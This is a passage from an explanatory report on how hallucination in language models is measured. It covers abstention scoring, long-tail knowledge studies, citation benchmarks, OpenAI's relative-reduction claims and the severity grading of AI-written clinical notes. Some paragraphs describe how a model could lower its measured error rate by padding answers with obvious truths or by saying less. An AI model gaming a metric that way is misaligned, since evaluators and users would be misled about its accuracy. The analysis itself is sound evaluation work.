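The same calculation works for real models. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon got about 10 more right than Argon and about 2.5 more wrong. Carbon is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about four times the credit for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold below about 0.8. Above that threshold, Argon is better because it gives fewer wrong answers.

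These comparisons are a little unfair to the bolder model, because they apply a new penalty to old answers. If the instructions had warned X that it would lose 19 points for a wrong answer, it might have abstained more often and given only the answers most likely to be right. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold. Artificial Analysis tells models that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better, so the instructions don't specify how cautious to be. Running the same questions at several stated thresholds could show whether a model adjusts its caution, which a single hallucination rate can't show.

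Other tests have only partly adopted the idea. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index, a newer collection of tests, includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and gives models an option to decline. That exam is one of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues examined. The company's main Intelligence Index uses another version of the exam and still counts only correct answers on it. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 percentage points to the Intelligence Index for accuracy and up to 5 for avoiding hallucinations. A model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would earn 5 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half right.

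### Domain scores

Artificial Analysis also publishes net scores for each of the six domains, and the best choice of model can depend on the domain. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led overall and in law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that chose the overall leader would have missed the model that scored highest on health questions. The smaller Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

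The colours in the domain chart run from the worst model in each domain to the best. A green square in health therefore means that a model did well compared with the others, and all of them might still be too unreliable for a clinic. Artificial Analysis published 600 questions from the first version, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this set is too small for reliable results by domain, so buyers can't use it to check a domain result properly. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the US and Britain, so a good score in law may mean little to a firm in Brazil.

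Within a domain, every question still has the same weight. One question in the first version is about how many arteries cross the rim of the pelvis in adult men. A wrong answer to it loses the model one point, and so would a wrong answer about the highest safe dose of a drug. In law, naming the wrong county for a farm in a 1963 Arkansas case would lose as many points as inventing a filing deadline. The test also can't measure whether a user would notice the error, because the models give only an answer, without an explanation that might look suspicious.

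Kalai and colleagues called it ideal but impractical to set penalties by the harm an error would do, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. This objection is fair for a public leaderboard with one set of penalties, but weaker for a hospital, which knows its users and could require 99% confidence for doses and much less for background facts.

A simpler option for the most cautious models is to have experts read every wrong answer and judge how dangerous it is. Argon gave only about 60 wrong answers to the 3,000 questions in version 1.1, or about ten per domain if they were evenly spread. A doctor could review ten wrong health answers in a few minutes. Artificial Analysis would have to arrange this itself because the questions are private.

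## Rare facts: where the errors concentrate

Whether a model can answer a question like those in AA-Omniscience depends partly on how often the fact appears in the text it learned from. Albert Einstein's birthday appears on many web pages, while a village doctor's may appear in a single obituary. Researchers call these rarely mentioned facts long-tail knowledge, because a chart of facts ordered by how often people write about them has a few tall bars at one end and a long, low tail.

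### Why a model errs on facts it has seldom seen

Kalai and colleagues, who blame test scoring for the persistence of hallucinations, also give a statistical argument for why base models hallucinate. A base model is the result of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

Their main example is birthdays, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. A model can learn to add from examples of other sums, but it can't know a birthday it hasn't read. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, 800 about famous people who each come up many times and 200 about people who each come up once. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who come up exactly once, here 20%.

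The singleton rate estimates how much the collection has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see new ones. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements are singletons, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

So about 20% of birthday questions from that source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. For these it can only guess, and a guess is right one time in 365. A base model will usually guess, because it imitates its training text, and people who write about a birthday nearly always give a date. Its error rate should therefore be at least about 20%. The argument uses the singletons only to estimate how many people are missing from the training data. The model may well remember the singletons' own birthdays, even though it saw each one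 only once.

The full result includes some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the corrections take off about two points and the minimum is 18%. With only 1,000 examples the minimum falls below zero, so the result is informative only for large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the minimum is close to the best possible.

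The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary. Many real facts aren't, since a surname can hint at someone's nationality.
- The training text contains no errors. Real text has plenty, which should push the error rate up.
- The questions come from the same mix as the training text. If users ask mostly about celebrities, the model will do better than the formula suggests.
- The model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining pushes models towards this, because a badly calibrated model could improve its training score with a simple adjustment.

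Post-training can remove the last assumption by teaching a model to say "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answered only from a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But abstention replaces a wrong answer with no answer, and the developer still has to decide how confident the model must be before it answers. Search can supply the missing fact if someone has published it and the search engine finds it. If the search fails, the model still has to guess or abstain.

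### Early experiments on popularity

Experiments on older models found the predicted pattern. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000.

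Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare facts simply because those questions are harder. People given the relevant text were most accurate on the rare questions, where the models were least accurate. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions for which many documents had been removed, which is good evidence that those documents had helped the model answer correctly.

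*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. Giving models a Wikipedia passage helped much more than increasing their size. With a passage, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on those 4,000 questions.

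Both experiments measured accuracy, which treats a wrong answer and an "I don't know" alike. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted the two separately in *Head-to-Tail*. They wrote about 18,000 questions on films, books, academics and general topics, and told the models to reply "unsure" when they weren't confident. They sorted the subjects by popularity into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The groups were very unequal in size, with more than 99.9% of film titles in the least popular one.

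| Share of all questions | Most popular | Middle | Least popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4, wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, correct | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |

Both models answered fewer questions correctly about obscure subjects, but only Llama 2 also gave more wrong answers. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers because it declined about 65% of the questions on the least popular subjects, compared with 36% on the most popular. When it did answer, it was wrong 46% of the time on the least popular subjects and 37% on the most popular. A hallucination rate computed over all questions would therefore have made GPT-4 look safest on the subjects where it gave the fewest correct answers.

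### Does the gap persist?

These models are long out of date, and current ones know far more. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that failures on rare knowledge have persisted while average performance improved. The newer experiments mostly support this, though they suggest that the failures have a different cause in the strongest models.

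In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail because they never stored a fact or because they can't retrieve it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. It counted as recalled only if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse (such as which band played its first gig at that club).

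Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning raised these figures to about 96% and 83%, so the model still failed to recall about one in six of the rare facts it had stored.

Smaller models still lack the facts altogether, and reasoning helps little. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, a 2025 test of Meta's Llama 3 8B, 5% of answers about the least popular subjects were correct, compared with 52% for the most popular. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b on 150,001 facts. Letting the model reason for about twenty times as long raised the share of facts it knew in Arabic by only 4.6 percentage points.

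*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. The best models got almost everything right at the easiest levels and about 22–28% at the hardest. Some of that drop comes from the test's design, because Li assigned questions to levels according to which models could answer them. A comparison without this problem asked each model about 345 computer scientists, requesting each researcher's field and one piece of work. On average, models recognised 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000.

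Li also found that a famous subject can have obscure facts. Thousands of pages may name a bridge while few give the year it opened. For the most prominent places and institutions, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding or opening year 47% of the time. They gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about years, where, as with birthdays, a plausible guess is usually wrong, but to less than 1% of questions about capital cities.

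*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that strong models make few errors on rare facts, though many of the facts it tests are probably less rare than the web pages they came from. Pan and colleagues wrote 1,094 questions about facts on which sources disagree, using pages that developers' quality filters would normally discard. The three strongest models gave at least one documented answer, and no wrong one, to more than 97% of the questions, although they gave both documented answers only about half the time. But Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia backed both answers, and one question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth.

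A medical test gives stronger evidence that errors don't always concentrate in rare facts. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), models matched terms in medical text to numbered codes in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. The researchers estimated how common each concept was from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. They found almost no relationship between that frequency and how often models made up a code (a correlation of −0.04, where 0 means none).

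One possible reason is that discharge summaries are mostly private, so the code for a condition that doctors write about every day may seldom appear in training text. If so, the result fits the singleton argument after all, but the hospital still can't assume that a model will be reliable on the terms its staff use most.

### HalluHard: detailed answers with citations

The answer in most of these tests is a name or a date. Lawyers and doctors usually want longer answers and ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that kind of use. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another model generates two follow-up questions based on the conversation, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

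A grading program then picks out individual claims, searches the web and reads the cited documents, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 coding questions but graded each answer as a whole, and marked it as hallucinated if, for example, it used a software package or function that doesn't exist.

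| Hallucination rate | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search cut the average by about 16 points for GPT-5.2 and halved it for Opus 4.5, both models from late 2025. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding. The average also mixes two units, since three columns are scored by claim and the coding column is scored by whole answer.

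Search was much better at fixing invented sources than unsupported claims about real ones. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A user who checked only that the cited paper existed would miss most of these errors. Depending on the model, 3–20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later in the conversation.

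A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination here, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the claims were false. That standard is reasonable for a legal brief but strict for casual use. The grader also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 research claims, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether a source supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

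The main test doesn't isolate rarity, since half of its research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations. Fan and colleagues looked at rarity in a separate set of 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models made things up more often about the real items and were more likely to decline questions about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure paper appears in the training data just enough to encourage a guess. If that's right, the riskiest questions are about things that barely appear in a model's training data, and a test that uses only invented names will make the model look more cautious than it is.

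### What an average hides

A rate averaged over ordinary use can be low even if a model does badly on rare facts, because people seldom ask about them. Suppose 95% of the questions an assistant gets are common ones, with an error rate of 1%, and 5% are rare ones, with an error rate of 40%. Its overall error rate would be about 3%.

| | Questions | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
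| Rare | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.95% | 295 |

The developer could truthfully report an error rate of 2.95%, but someone who asks only rare questions would get a wrong answer 40% of the time, nearly 14 times the reported rate. That person might be tracing ancestors in a small town or have a disease that few doctors have seen. Rare questions make up 5% of the total and account for about two thirds of the errors.

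The overall error rate can also fall while the model gets worse for these users. If a new version halved the error rate on common questions to 0.5% but raised it to 45% on rare ones, the overall rate would fall from 2.95% to about 2.7%. A developer that tracked only the overall rate would count this as progress.

The gap is probably wider among the errors users miss, since they are more likely to notice a mistake about something many people know. If users caught 80% of the errors on common questions and 20% of those on rare ones, they would miss 19 errors on common questions and 160 on rare ones. Almost 90% of the missed errors would then come from 5% of the questions.

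These figures are invented, and the real ones depend on the product and its users. A developer could make its hallucination rate more informative by reporting it separately for common and rare subjects, as Sun and colleagues did. Wikipedia page views are a free but crude measure of a subject's popularity.

### Facts that are too obscure to test

Breaking results down by popularity would still leave out the most obscure facts. Test-makers need an answer key, and usually a second source to confirm each answer, so they discard many of the facts that few people could check.

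Calderon and colleagues started with 5,000 candidate facts and kept fewer than half. They dropped a fact if any of its questions was unclear or if a web search turned up more than one answer to any of them. Pan and colleagues generated 8,254 questions and kept 13% after removing duplicates and checking the answers against public sources. When Li tried to add more varied facts about obscure subjects, 33–46% of the candidates failed an independent web check. Fan and colleagues exclude from the denominator any claims that the grader can't verify.

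Discarding these facts is good practice, since some were surely false and a wrong answer key would penalise models for correct answers. But it means that the tests cover only rare facts that someone has documented well. We can learn little from them about how accurate models are on a parish council's decision in 1987, the safety record of a small factory or the career of an ordinary nurse.

Models probably know fewer such facts, but it is less clear whether they also hallucinate more about them. If asked about a nurse who left no trace in its training data, a model may decline to answer, as models tended to do when asked about the papers Fan and colleagues invented. Or it may make up a plausible career from the details in the question. Public tests can't settle this, because mostly only the nurse and a few colleagues could check the answers.

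In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at the Swedish university KTH, avoided the problem by asking models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counting the false statements. Of the 33 models in the results table, 13 made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro made four, Grok 4 made nine, and OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

The errors were believable, and a recruiter reading one of these biographies would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. Several models dated the doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. Others named the wrong thesis supervisor, invented research groups with acronyms, or wrongly credited Monperrus with a prestigious European research grant.

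The test is too small to rank models. It uses one prompt about one person, and Monperrus queried the models on various dates over ten months. It also counts errors without dividing by the number of claims, which favors short answers. The longest biography was eight times as long as the shortest. The shortest came from GPT-5 nano, one of the 13 models with no errors. Six of those 13 used phrases such as "I don't have", so some of them may have scored well partly by saying less.

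Monperrus describes the test as representative of questions about average people. That seems generous, because an academic with published papers and open-source software has left far more text online than most people. A model that answers correctly about Monperrus could still invent facts about someone with little written about them.

The method is also hard to automate. When Monperrus gave Gemini 3 Pro a list of the known false statements, it found 87.5% of those in the biographies, and almost everything it flagged was correct. But it could only look for errors that Monperrus had already identified, so catching a new one would still require someone who knew the truth. The hospital's pharmacists and ward staff could do this for local rules and equipment that no public test covers, by writing the questions and marking the answers themselves.

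## OpenAI's claim of 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims

OpenAI can build tests from people's conversations with ChatGPT, which public tests can't use. In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model for all ChatGPT users and gave two results from internal tests. The model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

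### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) plots both models' error rates in a chart, which the text of the announcement doesn't give, and explains how the company measured them. OpenAI used three sets of prompts: one representing ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, one from conversations that users flagged, and one of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A language model with web access checked the responses for factual errors, and OpenAI calculated the percentage of claims that were wrong and the percentage of responses with at least one error.

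OpenAI calls the first set its primary one, and it is probably the closest of the three to ordinary use, but the announcement gives no figure for it. According to the system card, the model improved on all three sets, particularly the high-stakes one, so the company's headline claim reports its biggest improvement.

The text of the card doesn't state how many prompts each set contains, which model did the grading or how often that grader agrees with people. It also gives no margin of error for the reductions, so "52.5%" may look more precise than it is. If GPT-5.3 Instant had made 200 errors and GPT-5.5 Instant 95 in the same number of claims, the reduction would be 52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 63%. With 2,000 and 950 errors, the interval would be about 49% to 56%. Both intervals are calculated as if errors were independent, but one misunderstanding can cause several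 errors in the same answer, which would widen them.

A relative reduction stays accurate if the grader misses the same share of each model's errors. If it missed half of them, both measured rates would be half the true ones, and the reduction would still be 52.5%. False alarms do distort the reduction, but they usually make it look smaller. If the true rate fell from 2% to 0.95% and the grader wrongly flagged 1% of correct claims, the measured reduction would be only about 35%.

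### Why the reduction needs a baseline

A 52.5% reduction could lower the share of wrong claims from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%. In the table below, each answer contains ten claims and the errors occur at random.

| | High baseline | Low baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, old model | 20% | 2% |
| Wrong claims, new model | 9.5% | 0.95% |
| Errors avoided per 1,000 claims | 105 | 10.5 |
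| Answers with an error, old model | 89% | 18% |
| Answers with an error, new model | 63% | 9% |

With the high baseline, the new model avoids ten times as many errors as with the low one, but most of its answers still contain at least one. The share of answers with an error falls by only 29%, because many of the old model's answers had several errors, and removing one doesn't make such an answer correct. With the low baseline, that share falls by about half.

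The relative reduction is enough to choose between the two models, since the newer one is better at either baseline, but deciding whether to check an answer requires knowing how many errors remain.

A reduction can look large or small depending on whether it is given in relative or absolute terms, as figures for an earlier OpenAI model show. According to the news site Aigazine, the share of incorrect claims fell from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the share of responses with a major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%. The first is a relative reduction of 47% but an absolute reduction of only 0.7 percentage points. The second is smaller in relative terms, at 34%, but larger in absolute terms, at three points. Because the rates for incorrect claims are so low, rounding them to one decimal place also makes the 47% figure imprecise, and the actual reduction could be anywhere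 from 41% to 52%.

OpenAI sometimes publishes absolute rates along with the relative change. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted, based on a simulation of ordinary ChatGPT use, a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%. A reader who saw only the 40% figure would probably be more alarmed than one who also saw the rates.

Even the absolute rates for GPT-5.5 Instant wouldn't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong in everyday use, because OpenAI chose prompts on which a model is likely to hallucinate. OpenAI warns that the results don't reflect how common errors are in production. Hard prompts are still sensible for comparing versions, for the same reason that Vectara replaced its easy test.

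### Could shorter answers explain the fall?

OpenAI promised "tighter" answers in the announcement. Shorter answers could in principle account for part of the 52.5% reduction, because a model can make fewer false claims by making fewer claims overall.

*OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant*, by the company DataNorth, reported that the new model's responses had about 30% fewer words on average. If so, and if the number of claims fell in proportion, the new model would make about 30% fewer wrong claims even if its error rate per claim stayed the same. That rate would need to fall by only about 32% for the total number of wrong claims to fall by 52.5%.

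The 30% figure comes from a single example, not an average. A caption in the Malay version of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* compares the two models' answers to a question about how to tell a coworker to stop talking so much. The new model's answer had 30.2% fewer words.

According to the system card, the new model gave longer answers to health questions. Their average length rose by 11% on the HealthBench test, from 1,724 to 1,922 characters, and by 21% on a version of the test based on clinicians' use, from 2,285 to 2,775. The model's scores on both tests also rose, even after OpenAI adjusted them for length. This makes it unlikely that the model improved on medical prompts just by saying less, although the hallucination test used different prompts and OpenAI doesn't report its answer lengths in the card's text.

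The 52.5% is most likely a reduction in the percentage of claims that are wrong, which is what the card measures, rather than in the total number of wrong claims. If so, shortening every answer by a third would not change the result, provided that the remaining claims were as reliable as the ones removed.

Dividing the number of false claims by the total number of claims lets a model lower its error rate by adding safe claims. An answer with ten claims, one of them false, has an error rate of 10%. If the model adds ten obvious truths, such as that patients should follow their doctor's advice, the rate falls to 5%, but the reader still sees the same false claim.

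So it helps that OpenAI also measures the share of responses with at least one error. The two measures improved by different amounts for GPT-5.5, the larger model released under the same version number. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, its individual claims were right about 23% more often than those of GPT-5.4, but the chance of any mistake in an answer fell by only 3%, because each answer contained more facts. The 23% probably means 23% fewer wrong claims, since a model can be right 23% more often only if its predecessor was right at most 81% of the time. On that reading, if errors are rare and random, about a quarter more claims per answer would reduce a 23% improvement to 3%.

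### Errors that users flagged

The 37.3% reduction comes from conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. These conversations are valuable because they contain real questions on which a model failed someone. But users can only report errors they notice, so the set leaves out unnoticed errors, which are more likely to cause harm.

The invented example from the section on rare facts shows how far this can distort a test. Users would notice 76 of the 95 errors on common questions but only 40 of the 200 on rare ones. If they flagged every error they noticed, about two thirds of the flagged errors would be on common questions, although about two thirds of all the errors were on rare ones.

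Flagged sets can also favour a new model over an old one. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, but on different prompts. If a tester collected prompts on which users had caught the first model failing, and both models gave the same answers as before, the first would fail on all of them and the second on none, even though the two are equally accurate. OpenAI collected its examples from users of unnamed "prior models", so it isn't clear how much this affected the comparison with GPT-5.3 Instant. The effect can't have been overwhelming, since the reduction was smaller on flagged conversations than on high-stakes prompts.

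The hallucination section of the GPT-5.6 system card, published in July 2026, reported results only for flagged conversations. It measured whether the new response contained any factual error and whether it repeated the specific error the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in the release, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often.

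The second measure is like a software regression test, which checks that an old bug hasn't come back. It is also easier to grade, because the grader can check for specific errors, as Gemini 3 Pro did when Monperrus gave it a list of known false statements. But a response can avoid the flagged error and still contain another one. A model that stops inventing a particular court case might cite a real case that doesn't support the argument, and only the first measure would count this as a failure. The small improvement on the first measure is therefore more informative about accuracy than the larger one on the second.

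OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.6 card that the flagged cases were especially prone to hallucination and "not a representative slice of all production traffic". It used the same two measures in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and told readers more explicitly to expect much higher error rates on these conversations than in production. This time, the new model clearly improved on both measures, making substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

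### High-stakes topics and severe errors

OpenAI deserves some credit for testing medicine, law and finance separately. Errors in these fields can harm people's health or make them lose money or a court case, so a reduction there matters more than the same reduction on questions about films.

But these labels describe only the topic of the prompt. Like Vectara's hallucination rate, OpenAI's measures give a trivial mistake the same weight as advice to take ten times the correct dose of a drug. If the old model made 200 errors and the new one made 95, OpenAI could correctly report a 52.5% reduction even if each model made ten dangerous errors.

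Severe errors also occur outside medicine, law and finance. If a model answers a question about cleaning a bathroom by recommending a mix of bleach and ammonia, following the advice could poison the user.

OpenAI's earlier tests graded errors crudely by severity. For the GPT-5 chart in the first section, OpenAI counted responses with at least one *major* incorrect claim, whereas for the GPT-5.5 Instant card it counted responses with any factual error. The newer measure is stricter but doesn't separate serious mistakes from small ones. OpenAI could report both measures and ask doctors and lawyers to grade a sample of the remaining errors by how much harm they would do.

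A hospital could conclude from the 52.5% figure that GPT-5.5 Instant was probably a better choice than GPT-5.3 Instant for medical questions, but it couldn't use the figure to decide whether staff may act on an answer without checking it.

### Newer claims

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update, reports that Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on each of the same three kinds of prompts. Luna reduced them by over 60% on high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on the other two kinds, so its high-stakes figure alone would have made it seem more accurate in general than it was.

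This result and the one from May may not share a common starting point, because OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice in between and may have changed the prompts or the grader. If the two could be combined, a 52.5% reduction followed by a 60% reduction would leave 19% of the original errors, a total reduction of 81%.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of its next flagship model, did include a baseline. It gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a relative reduction of 66%. The 4.2% is unrelated to the figure that Voss reported for Gemini 4 Carbon. The 66% probably isn't comparable with the 52.5%. OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment, and the announcement describes a test of "capability hallucination" in which Astra was three times less likely to make inaccurate statements about what it can do. The ratio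 of 12.2 to 4.2 is close to three, so the two are probably the same test. A model that never falsely claims to have sent an email could do well on that test and still get drug doses wrong.

The published rates also changed around the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. The temporary figures raised the relative reduction from 66% to 79%, even though they narrowed the gap between the models from 8 percentage points to 7.4. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimates, and that most tests have noise of "a few percentage points", which is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the system card omits even the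 number of test items, which readers would need to estimate the noise.

A more comparable claim came in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT. The system card, as described in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026), reports that the model hallucinates much less often than GPT-6 Sol on prompts for which users had reported factual errors. Its error rate is about the same as GPT-6 Sol's on other factual prompts and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones. These results therefore give users little reason to expect safer medical answers from upgrading.

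## Clinical notes: grading errors by severity

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Several research teams have graded the errors in such notes by how much harm each could do. OpenAI's error rates for GPT-5.5 Instant don't measure that potential harm.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 notes sentence by sentence. Nearly all the notes were based on recordings of mock consultations between real clinicians and actors playing patients. The study consisted of 18 experiments of 25 notes each. Clinicians wrote the notes in one experiment, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote them in the rest. The researchers varied the prompt or the steps of the process between the GPT-4 experiments.

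### Major and minor errors

Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise.

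| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Minor errors | 107 | 1,426 |

One major hallucination was an urgent referral to the emergency department that the doctor had never mentioned. A minor one was added advice to rest and keep taking Advil. Leaving out that a patient had no allergies was a major omission. The grade depends on the patient as well as on the kind of fact. Leaving out that a patient with asthma didn't smoke was minor, but leaving out that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs a day was major, because smoking is a risk factor for heart attacks.

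Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. A single hallucination was more than twice as likely as a single omission to be major, meaning that it could change a patient's care. But there were nine times as many omissions, so they made up 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%. A hallucination rate would have left these out, even if it counted only major errors.

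### What happened when the prompt changed

The prompt in Experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was "life or death". The prompt in Experiment 8 left out the warning and included more specific instructions, such as always recording whether the patient had drug allergies. In Experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. In Experiment 11, it filled in a structured form designed for electronic health records. Each row of the table covers 25 notes.

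| | All hallucinations | Major hallucinations | All omissions | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3 | 9 | 4 | 138 | 24 |
| Experiment 8 | 8 | 1 | 84 | 10 |
| Experiment 5 | 54 | 25 | 235 | 47 |
| Experiment 11 | 3 | 2 | 54 | 0 |

Between Experiments 3 and 8, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, but the total only fell from 9 to 8 because minor ones rose from 5 to 7 (Asgari and colleagues' 2024 preprint). A developer who tracked only the total would have seen almost no change. But the numbers are very small, and if the two prompts were equally good, five major hallucinations would still split at least this unevenly about three times in eight. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is better evidence that the new prompt helped, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

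Total and major hallucinations did rise together when a change made the notes much worse. Extracting facts first multiplied both by about six compared with Experiment 3, so either count would have been enough to detect the problem.

The hallucination count was least informative about the structured form. Experiment 6, an earlier version of Experiment 11, produced 4 hallucinations and 61 major omissions. After three rounds of prompt changes, Experiment 11 produced 3 hallucinations and no major omissions. Nearly all of the improvement was in omissions, which a hallucination rate doesn't count.

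### From sentences to notes

Doctors sign whole notes, so the rate per note matters more to them than the rate per sentence. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% per sentence means 42 hallucinated sentences per 100 notes, 19 of them major. There were also 64 major omissions per 100 notes.

At the error rates in the study, the notes of a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would contain eight or nine hallucinated sentences a day, nearly four of them major, and about 13 major omissions. If the doctor read the 1.47% hallucination rate as a rate per note rather than per sentence, they would expect one hallucination every three or four days.

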